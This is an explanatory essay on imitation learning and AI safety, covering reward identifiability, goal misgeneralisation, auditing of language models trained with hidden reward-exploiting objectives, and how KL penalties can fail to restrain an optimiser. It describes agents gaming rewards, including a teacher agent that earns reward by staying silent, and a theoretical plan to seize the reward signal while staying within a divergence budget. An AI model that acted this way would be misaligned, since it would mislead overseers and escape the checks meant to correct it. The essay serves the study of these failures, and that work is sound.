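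Bengio and colleagues also exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and misuse by people who receive honest answers. They leave corrections for finite data and finite computation to later work, so they can't calculate how large $\delta_t$ is for a given network. Their theorem doesn't cover adversarial queries, a rigged prior or dataset, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting.

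*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of LawZero's wider plan, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because many causal models fit the same correlations. A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answers that such a system would only be indexing human knowledge. LawZero's design uses the order of events and allows records of past experiments as data. But the objection still matters for the guardrail, which has to estimate what releasing an answer would cause. If two causal models fit all the records equally well and only one predicts harm, $P_n$ averages their predictions in proportion to their prior weights, and more computation only reproduces that average more precisely.

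Predictions that change what they predict pose a related difficulty. The design deals with this by using hypothetical questions about what would happen if the system released a given answer, whether or not it would actually do so. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

According to the critique, a true answer can also be unsafe. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it works only if the predictor detects the danger. A network may also encode information that its stated probabilities do not reflect. Bengio and colleagues require the system to explain its answers through statements whose probabilities $Q$ also estimates, which should penalise inconsistencies. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of the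 network's internal information might not be expressible in words.

### How far training is Bayesian

Hubinger discussed the difference between Bayesian updating and real training in 2021, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first objected that Cohen's paper assumed the trained model was a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models. But Hubinger still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

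Cohen agreed that neural networks are the harder case because they lack error bounds. He suggested that if the problem were solved for ideal Bayesians but not for networks, greater intelligence might eliminate it. Hubinger replied that eliminating it would require less efficient training, not more intelligent models. He argued that developers will prefer gradient descent to a search over all hypotheses, however much computing power they have.

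Kosoy considered the contrast too sharp. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, meaning that it needs little data relative to some rich prior. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but doubted that this would yield error bounds. If gradient descent finds roughly the single most probable model, it doesn't supply the several top models that the querying imitator has to compare. Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starting points. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake and never trigger a query.

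Kosoy also proposed training a network to abstain, using synthetic environments where the true probabilities $q_i$ are known. For predicted probabilities $p_i$, the reward would be

$$1 - (1-\delta)\max_i \frac{p_i + \epsilon}{q_i + \epsilon},$$

and abstaining would earn zero. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, predicting is worse than abstaining whenever the network overstates any outcome by more than about 11%. Testing the network in $n$ environments, each for as long as its intended use, could reduce the chance of failure to around $1/n$. Kosoy conceded that this would be prohibitively expensive. Hubinger objected that rewarding this behaviour doesn't guarantee that the network pursues the reward. He has since been more hopeful about predictors in particular. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that prediction is a simple objective and therefore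 easier to instil than most.

In 2021, Chris Mingard and others compared how often gradient descent found a given function on small classification tasks with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two were strongly correlated, which suggests that training is roughly Bayesian for the functions it finds often. This provides little evidence about a dangerous function that Bayesian sampling would find once in a trillion runs but gradient descent would find once in a thousand.

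Other experiments test whether a trained network's predictions are Bayesian. In 2025, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks with a known exact posterior. The networks matched it to within about a thousandth of a bit. The same year, Daniel Wurgaft and others found that a mixture of two Bayesian predictors closely describes transformers trained on families of simple tasks. One predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, the other's covers the whole family, and the balance between the two predictors shifts during training. A network can therefore be nearly Bayesian throughout training while its effective prior changes.

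Large language models were less Bayesian in a 2025 study by Linlu Qiu and others, which asked them to infer a user's flight preferences over several rounds. Their recommendations improved much less with new evidence than those of an exact Bayesian program. Training the models on that program's guesses brought them closer to it, and the improvement carried over to other tasks. All these comparisons measure average agreement on ordinary queries, so a network could do well on them and still be wrong on the 100 queries in a million that Assumption 4.13 leaves open.

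## Why matching behaviour does not identify the objective

Suppose the company's program now answers every kind of email in the sales rep's records exactly as she did. We still cannot determine from her behaviour what she, as the demonstrator, wants or what the program pursues, if it pursues anything. She may want her clients' problems solved, while the program may have learned to write whatever ends the conversation. Her objective is not identifiable from her behaviour alone, even with unlimited records.

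### Two rewards, one policy

Suppose clients complain about faulty equipment, and the rep has three possible replies. Her objective could be the number of problems solved or the number of complaints that stop. The table gives the probability of each result.

| Reply | Problem solved | Complaint stops |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Offer a credit | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Arrange a repair | 0.9 | 0.8 |
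| Block the client's address (new) | 0 | 1 |

A repair is the best of the first three replies under both rewards, so a rep who always picks the best reply leaves the same record whichever reward she follows. Then the company installs software that lets her block a client's address. A repair is still best under the first reward, but blocking is best under the second. We can't tell which she would choose, even from ten thousand recorded repairs.

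In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy in an environment with finitely many states. Let $R$ list the reward in each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Let $P_1$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's choices, and $P_a$ those under an alternative action $a$. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative,

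$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

$(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the condition requires that no other action lead to states with a higher value on average. The reward $R = 0$ always satisfies it, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many others. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that one can add to any reward the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state:

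$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, and it never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 10 in the state "quote sent" and 0 elsewhere. Sending a quote then earns an extra 9. Leaving that state one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the two cancel. Over a whole lifetime, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Someone who read the shaped reward might conclude that the demonstrator loves sending quotes, although it leads to the same choices as the original reward.

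### What more data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what unlimited data of different kinds would reveal about a reward. It treats each kind of data as a function $f$ of the true reward, and each use of the learned reward as another function $g$. The data are sufficient for a use if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. Ambiguity about the reward is therefore harmful only if it affects that use.

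A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than a perfect one. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of each choice is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$. With $\beta = 5$, a customer service rep whose objective is to solve problems arranges a repair for 88% of complaints, while one whose objective is to stop complaints does so for 55%. A few dozen replies would usually be enough to tell them apart. If $\beta$ is known, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and for shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average reward the same.

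But even exact frequencies don't constrain the reward for blocking a client, because she has never had that option. A third reward function could match the first on the three old replies and assign 1 to blocking. It would predict the same frequencies as the first, but would make blocking the best choice once that option was available.

A learned reward can also be wrong when the options stay the same but the probabilities of their outcomes change. Suppose half of the clients who receive a trial order become regular clients, and the true reward for sending one is 1 whether or not they do. A learned reward of $1 + x$ if the client stays and $1 - x$ if the client leaves averages 1 for every $x$, so her choices can't distinguish between values of $x$. In a region where 60% of clients stay, the average becomes $1 + 0.2x$. With $x = 10$ it is 3, but with $x = -10$ it is −1, and the program would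 avoid trial orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on what happens after the action, this ambiguity can give any average reward wherever the outcome probabilities have changed.

Data from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity, and so can asking someone to compare pairs of short histories. If the person errs more often when two histories are close in value, as the Boltzmann model assumes, we can infer from the error rates how much better one is than the other. Unlimited comparisons would then determine the reward for every possible transition. This requires knowing how people make mistakes, a strong assumption that is easy to underestimate.

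### Rational, anti-rational or neither

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all her skills and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. At least three pairs fit any policy.

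| Description | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$ |
| Anti-rational | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ |
| Reflex | follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 |

Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help, because all three pairs of planner and reward fit her complete policy. For any reward, there is a planner that produces her behaviour. A system that tries to serve her therefore can't rule out doing very badly. Whatever policy it adopts, under some reward that fits her behaviour its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

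The universal prior favours simple explanations, but this does not remove the ambiguity. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does the pair that reverses both, and the reversal takes only a short instruction to describe. If that instruction is ten bits long, the reversed pair starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the original. Further observations never change that ratio, because the two pairs make identical predictions.

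The three pairs in the table are also nearly as short as any fitting pair can be. Every fitting pair must contain enough information to produce her policy, and these three add almost nothing more. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account of her wants and biases is much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate and wine. They argue for this from psychology and the failure of past attempts to find a simple account, but they do not prove it.

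People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as nearly rational behaviour, and that no one could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. A machine that infers rewards would need such assumptions too.

An imitator doesn't have to separate the demonstrator's reward from her planner, because it needs only her policy, and all the reward-planner pairs lead to the same policy. A system that inferred $R_\pi$ and maximised it would copy her, mistakes included. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants a program to do better than the demonstrator, or to pursue her aims in situations where her policy is unknown.

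### The right answer for the wrong reason

The rep's goals don't determine how the program works. Zero training error fixes the program's outputs only on the histories in the training data. Suppose the program answers each email yes or no based on ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 kinds of email, and the records cover 1,000 of them. Then $2^{24}$ rules, or nearly 17 million, match the records perfectly and differ only on the remaining 24 kinds. The program could implement any of these rules with a lookup table, a set of habits or a search for replies that achieve some goal.

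A program can also rely on something that correlates with the demonstrator's choice but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on.

In a simplified version, 10,000 recorded steps contain ten spells of braking, each 20 steps long, and the light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each spell and the first step after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 99.8% accurate. But when the program drives using this rule, it never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking turns it on.

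De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in a simple car problem, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. Networks with and without this addition predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

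The paper also reproduces results by Dequan Wang and others for two programs that drive in a realistic video game. The programs had the same design, but only one received the car's recent path.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

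The collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, but the program that predicted less well scored better on every measure of actual driving.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train a policy for every possible set of relevant inputs, then ask the expert about the situations where these policies disagree most. Cohen and colleagues use a similar rule for queries. Querying the expert helped in the car problem and the hopping task but not in the Atari games, where running the candidate policies and comparing their scores worked better. Later remedies need no expert queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recorded data to address the problem of programs that repeat the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting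 state to find inputs that the program should ignore.

These failures of imitation don't show a program pursuing a goal of its own. A car that waits for a brake light before braking is incompetent. Experiments with reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, have produced something closer to a wrong objective.

### Agents that learned a different goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

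In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. This can be worse than incompetence, because the agent applies all its skill to reaching the wrong result.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | It chose the gem 89% of the time |
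| Reward for opening chests, with keys scarce | Keys plentiful | It collected every key, though half were useless |

"Go right" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned, so the researchers examined its two parts separately. One part estimates how promising each situation is, and the other chooses actions. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where its estimates were highest. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may not have a single objective.

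Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward information there, also generalised correctly. All these fixes require either that somebody knows the situations in which the coin is not at the wall or that the agent encounters them.

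If a player always finds the coin at the right-hand end, an imitator trained on her moves could not determine whether she is seeking the coin or the right-hand end. It would have even less information than an agent trained on the reward, because recordings of her moves don't show what earned the reward.

### Searching for a planted objective

Closer inspection might reveal an objective that ordinary behaviour doesn't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others tested this on a language model they had trained to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather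 than 47 separate habits.

Four teams had three days to find the model's planted objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. One failure doesn't prove that questioning a model can't reveal its objective, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Most of the planted objective came from rewarded behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence about reinforcement learning than about pure imitation.

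Another group at Anthropic, where Marks works, later built an agent that investigated the same model and found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the system pooled many investigations. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and others published AuditBench, a set of 56 language models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their auditing agent did best with tools that generated many different questions for the model, a result that supports behavioural tests more than the earlier contest did. The agent had more trouble with models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations than with those that had learned it from documents, which suggests that imitators may be harder to audit.

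The researchers can easily judge success in these tests because they know what they planted. An auditor of the sales program doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find, so finding nothing could mean either that nothing is there or that the search was too weak.

### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its causal model of the world. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every action in the training environment. The observer sees those results, including the utility, but not the model.

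In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here A and B. Blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1 and affects the outcome. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that sets the blood-pressure variable to 1. Among patients who already had that value, the observer knows how each treatment did. The others could respond in any way once the drug changes them. The expected utility $Y$ of treatment $d$ with the variable set to $z$ therefore satisfies

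$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(d, z)] \;\le\; P_d(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_d(z),$$

where $do$ marks an intervention.

| Treatment | Value 1, good outcome | Value 1, bad outcome | Value 0 | Possible success rate with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The advantage of B over A could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. The paper gives two models that agree on all the data. In one, the success rates with the drug are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, while in the other they are 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A.

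If 90% of patients already had the value 1, the ranges would be much narrower. Suppose 60% of all patients had that value and did well under B, while 40% had it and did well under A. The success rates with the drug would then lie between 60% and 70% for B and between 40% and 50% for A, so the observer could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are the best possible. If the bounds don't rule out an action, some model that fits all the data would lead the agent to choose it. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges further.

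However, if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, no data can let the observer rule out any action. Partial knowledge of the change may not be enough either. If the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have the value 1, but nobody specifies why, the paper's lower bounds on each treatment's advantage are −0.55 for B and −1 for A, and the bound for A is no better than it would be with no data.

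The agent's beliefs about fairness are just as hard to identify. For example, an observer cannot tell from the data whether the agent believes that a patient would have done better as a member of another group, because no patient is ever seen in both groups.

For beliefs about harm, the data do impose limits, although the paper's formula seems to contain a slip. If both treatments always work, neither can harm anyone compared with the other, but the printed lower bound on harm is then 1. The usual reasoning about such probabilities gives, for a treatment that succeeds with probability $q$ and a default that succeeds with probability $q_0$,

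$$\max(0,\; q_0 - q) \;\le\; \text{harm} \;\le\; \min(q_0,\; 1 - q).$$

In the example, B succeeds in 60% of patients and A in 40%, so the AI could believe that B harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40% of all patients by failing where A would have worked.

All these bounds assume that the observer can see the utility the agent maximises. That assumption fails under goal misgeneralisation. If the AI maximises a substitute for the recorded outcome, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer cannot rule out any action. If the substitute outcome is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good, the lower bounds are −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. The 90% assumption still allows a substitute that counts nearly every outcome as good.

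The theory also fits an imitator poorly. A copy of the sales rep need not maximise anything, and her records show only the results of the choices she made. An observer predicting how the copy will behave in a new market therefore usually knows less than Bellot and colleagues assume.

### If behaviour matches, does the objective matter?

A defender of imitation can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't matter. If the program gives every reply the same probability as the rep would, on every history that will ever occur, then in a fair environment everything that follows has the same probability too. This is because the program's objective and other inner workings can affect clients only through the emails it sends.

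The querying imitator shows why this reply is strong. Suppose its top set contains both "brake for pedestrians" and "brake if the light is on". The first time a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the two policies disagree, so the program queries the driver, and her answer rules out the wrong policy. The CoinRun ambiguity would take one query to resolve, at the first level where the coin isn't in its usual place. An imitator that never stops learning doesn't need its training data to settle every question in advance, provided the demonstrator can answer in time. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, "act as she would" is a use that tolerates complete ignorance of her reward.

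The reply depends on the phrase "every history that will ever occur". A history grows with every step, so none occurs twice. Even after a program has answered a million emails, each history it acts on is new to it, and what it does depends on how it generalises. A single trained network may represent only one answer to whether the objective is the coin or the wall, in which case no disagreement triggers a query.

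The company can also undo the protection without noticing. To save money, it might freeze the program once it performs well and stop having the rep answer queries. The program then receives no new evidence that could distinguish two policies that had agreed until that day. The company might also adapt the program to a new product with a little extra training. Two networks that behaved identically before this training can behave differently afterwards, because it acts on their inner workings. The reply applies to a program that keeps learning from its demonstrator, and gives little assurance about one that people have stopped supervising or have altered.

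### Is faithful imitation as hard as alignment?

Some supporters of imitation go further and argue that it may be the easiest route to alignment, meaning AI systems that act on people's actual values. They say an aligned AI needs a detailed model of a person's values and must also care about those values, and that the second part is hard to get exactly right. In their view, an imitator needs only the model, because a system that runs a model of the person acts on her values just as she does. They add that any other solution would have to build such a model anyway, so faithful imitation is about as hard as alignment itself.

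The first half of this argument is sound if the demonstrator is safe and the imitation stays faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, but most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. A model of the rep that is accurate for ordinary email but wrong about blocking clients does not represent her values in any useful sense. The second half is less convincing, because a program that schedules deliveries and asks before doing anything unusual could be safe without modelling anybody in detail.

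Other writers doubt that imitation can be faithful over long periods, because people learn. Someone who knows little about a subject can become an expert in it over several years. These writers think an imitator can copy how a person works something out in seconds, but not how she works it out over months.

The sceptics offer a test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose someone trains a network on a record of AlphaZero's whole development up to a rating of 2500, the level of a grandmaster. The sceptics are confident that the network could not then improve to 3500 by itself, with no further games or changes to its weights. A player rated 2500 would score only about 0.3% of the points against one rated 3500. They conclude that a machine that learns like AlphaZero needs AlphaZero's learning method, and that the same holds for a machine that learns like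 a person.

One answer is that a language model could write the search out as text. A Go board with an estimated value for each point takes several hundred tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), so a model with room for 200,000 tokens could hold about 200 boards. It could write out possible moves, compare the results and correct its estimates. But the proposal also involves updating the model's weights on the corrected estimates, and the sceptics' test rules out weight updates. Supporters reply that better methods will imitate for longer, and that a faithful imitation of somebody who learns must also learn.

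The theorems already cover a demonstrator who learns, because her policy depends on the whole history and so includes how she will respond to what she learns from it. If the rep changes how she handles complaints after three bad years, that change is part of the policy the imitator is trying to match. But the hypothesis class has to contain policies with that much memory. A program that uses only the last hundred emails cannot represent a person who remembers three years, so it has the same problem as any imitator whose hypothesis class omits the demonstrator's true policy.

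The sceptics' objection matters most for what the company does next. If its imitator stops improving where a person would have kept learning, the obvious remedy is to add training that rewards good results. The sceptics illustrate the danger with Pac-Man, a game in which the player can eat ghosts for points. A program that imitates players who never eat the ghosts won't eat them either. If its makers then train it to raise its score, it will soon start eating them, because sparing them earns no points.

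## Using a convergent predictor to restrain another agent

A company that trains its imitator with rewards for good results needs to keep the program from behaving in ways the sales rep never would. The usual method is to keep a copy of the imitator from before this training and penalise the trained program for departing from the copy's predictions. The convergence theorems cover those predictions on histories like the rep's. But the trained program searches for whatever earns reward, and the search may lead it to histories where the copy predicts poorly.

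### A penalty for departing from the imitator

Let $\pi_0$ be the frozen imitator and $R$ the reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is averaged over the program's own replies, so it is large when the program often gives replies that the imitator considers improbable. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution:

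$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets RL with a KL penalty for diverging from an imitator as a Bayesian update in which the imitator is the prior and the reward takes the place of evidence.

Suppose blocking a client earns a reward of 1, every other reply earns 0, and the imitator blocks with probability one in a million. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained program blocks about 2% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it blocks 99.8% of the time. If the imitator's probability were exactly zero, the program would never block, however small $\lambda$ was.

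Designers can also fix a budget for the total divergence. Even if the imitator copies the rep perfectly, a budget of 1 nat lets the program raise the probability of an outcome from one in a billion to about 6%, and a budget of 10 nats lets it raise the probability to about 52%. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that the penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. That holds only if the budget is far below 1 nat or the base policy rules out the outcomes.

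A learned imitator rarely rules anything out. Suppose the rep never blocks anyone and the imitator blocks with probability 0.01. The divergence from the rep to the imitator is about 0.01 nats. If a program copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the program to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the program to the rep is infinite, because the program sometimes does what she never does. The $\ln(1/w)$ bound limits only the divergence from the rep to the imitator, so it gives no protection here.

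### Waiting for something new

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that more data hardly helps. It assumes that the imitator is a Bayesian mixture $\xi$ over all programs, in which a program's weight halves for each extra bit of its length.

Suppose no client has ever written in Welsh. For every hypothesis about the rep, the class contains another that agrees with it until the first Welsh email and then carries out a plan for near-maximal reward. Her records can't count against this altered hypothesis, because they contain no Welsh email. If its program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. The mixture therefore gives the plan a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ once a Welsh email arrives. An agent that then follows the plan for the rest of its life uses at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats of its budget, where

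$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr).$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $x$, $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $E$ is the unprecedented event. The plan's expected utility exceeds $v$, which can be any value below the best achievable. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search and is the same for every event. The paper's version of the bound divides by $\ln 2$ and is also valid, but it is about twice as large.

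The last term is the least intuitive, because the probability $\xi(h)$ of the whole history may have an enormous number of digits. But one can choose $v$ to make the product a round number. For a history containing a million bits of information, a product within 1% of the best possible value takes roughly 36 bits, or 25 nats, to describe. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a lifetime budget of a few nats, but it shows that a moderately larger budget can let the agent pursue the reward almost optimally, regardless of how the rep would behave.

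The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because it uses up simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate, they compare how long it takes to describe the simplest new event in a person's last month and in her second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars similarly keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

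Whether the plan is harmful is a separate question. The argument for danger assumes that the reward is flawed, so that bad behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal, earns the most, and that the agent is clever enough to find a plan for doing this.

The agent incurs the penalty for the switch only once because the mixture updates on the agent's actions as evidence about the rep. After a few steps of the plan, the altered hypotheses gain weight and the mixture assigns high probability to the remaining steps. Ortega and colleagues described this delusion, and here it helps an optimiser. If the mixture updated only on actions that the rep chose, the same proof would allow a penalty of up to $\Delta \ln 2$ nats at every step, so a fixed limit on the lifetime total might stop the plan.

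Limiting total variation distance instead of the divergence is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, the only actions the agent takes with higher probability than the base policy are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base policy is the rep herself. With a limit of 1%, for example, the agent would shift the full 1% of probability to those actions.

### A teacher who says nothing

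Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

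The unmodified model was also the base policy. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network whose total divergence from the base policy could not exceed a fixed limit in each episode. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

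The agents learned to stay silent, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and a silent teacher can collect this reward many times in one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in its first few turns, after which the base model assigned a high probability to further silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns into the transcript. With a budget of 10 nats, it could not stay silent every time, but it used almost the whole budget trying.

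Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts and chose which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

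The 95% margins range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. The divergence per token would therefore be misleading on its own, since it falls as the episode gets longer.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something the base model does in only one of $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they did not count, that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent behaved less like the people who wrote the training data than like the base model that imitates them.

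The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can switch a predictor to a simple pattern with little penalty, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Mixtral is not a Bayesian mixture over programs, and silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem relies on maximal reward having a short description. A silent teacher is also far less serious than a catastrophe, as the researchers acknowledge.

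### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the divergence but replacing the mixture with the querying imitator's minimum over its top policies. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the minimum for every action always stays at or below the rep's own probability of taking it. An agent's divergence from these minima is then at least as large as its divergence from the rep, so keeping the first within a budget keeps the second within it too. They describe this as changing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The minimum forbids any action to which even one top policy assigns zero probability, whereas the mixture only discourages actions that have very low probability when all the policies are averaged.

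This protection requires leaving the agent's own actions out of the posterior update, as the querying imitator does. Otherwise the agent could remove the demonstrator's true policy from the top set by behaving unlike her.

The minima usually add up to less than 1, so acting uses up the allowed nats quickly. In the discount example, before the rep has answered anyone, the minima are 0.1 for granting and 0.1 for refusing. A program that always replies uses at least $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats on each such request, so a limit of 10 nats allows only six. The program must therefore be allowed to decline to act, and ideally to hand the request to the rep. No practical approximation exists yet. An ensemble of networks might serve, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

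Even the ideal version limits only how far the agent can depart from the rep's behavior. With a KL budget of 1 nat, something she does once in a billion times can still become 6% likely for the agent. The constraint also limits how far the agent can surpass her.

### A guard that heeds the most worrying theory

A guard can instead let the agent propose any action and block the proposals that look dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that uses a posterior over theories of how the world works. Each theory $i$ predicts a probability $h_i$ that a proposed action will cause harm. The guard needs an upper bound on $h_*$, the probability predicted by the true theory, even though it has not identified which theory is true.

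The key fact also underlies the querying imitator's guarantee: the expected inverse of the truth's posterior weight never rises. Write $P(*)$ for the true theory's prior weight and $P(* \mid D)$ for its weight after the data $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step,

$$P(* \mid D) \ge \delta\, P(*).$$

The bound on harm then takes one line. Multiply and divide $h_*$ by the truth's posterior weight, replace the denominator with its lower limit, and replace the numerator with the largest such product over all theories:

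$$h_* = \frac{P(* \mid D)\, h_*}{P(* \mid D)} \;\le\; \frac{\max_i P(i \mid D)\, h_i}{\delta\, P(*)}.$$

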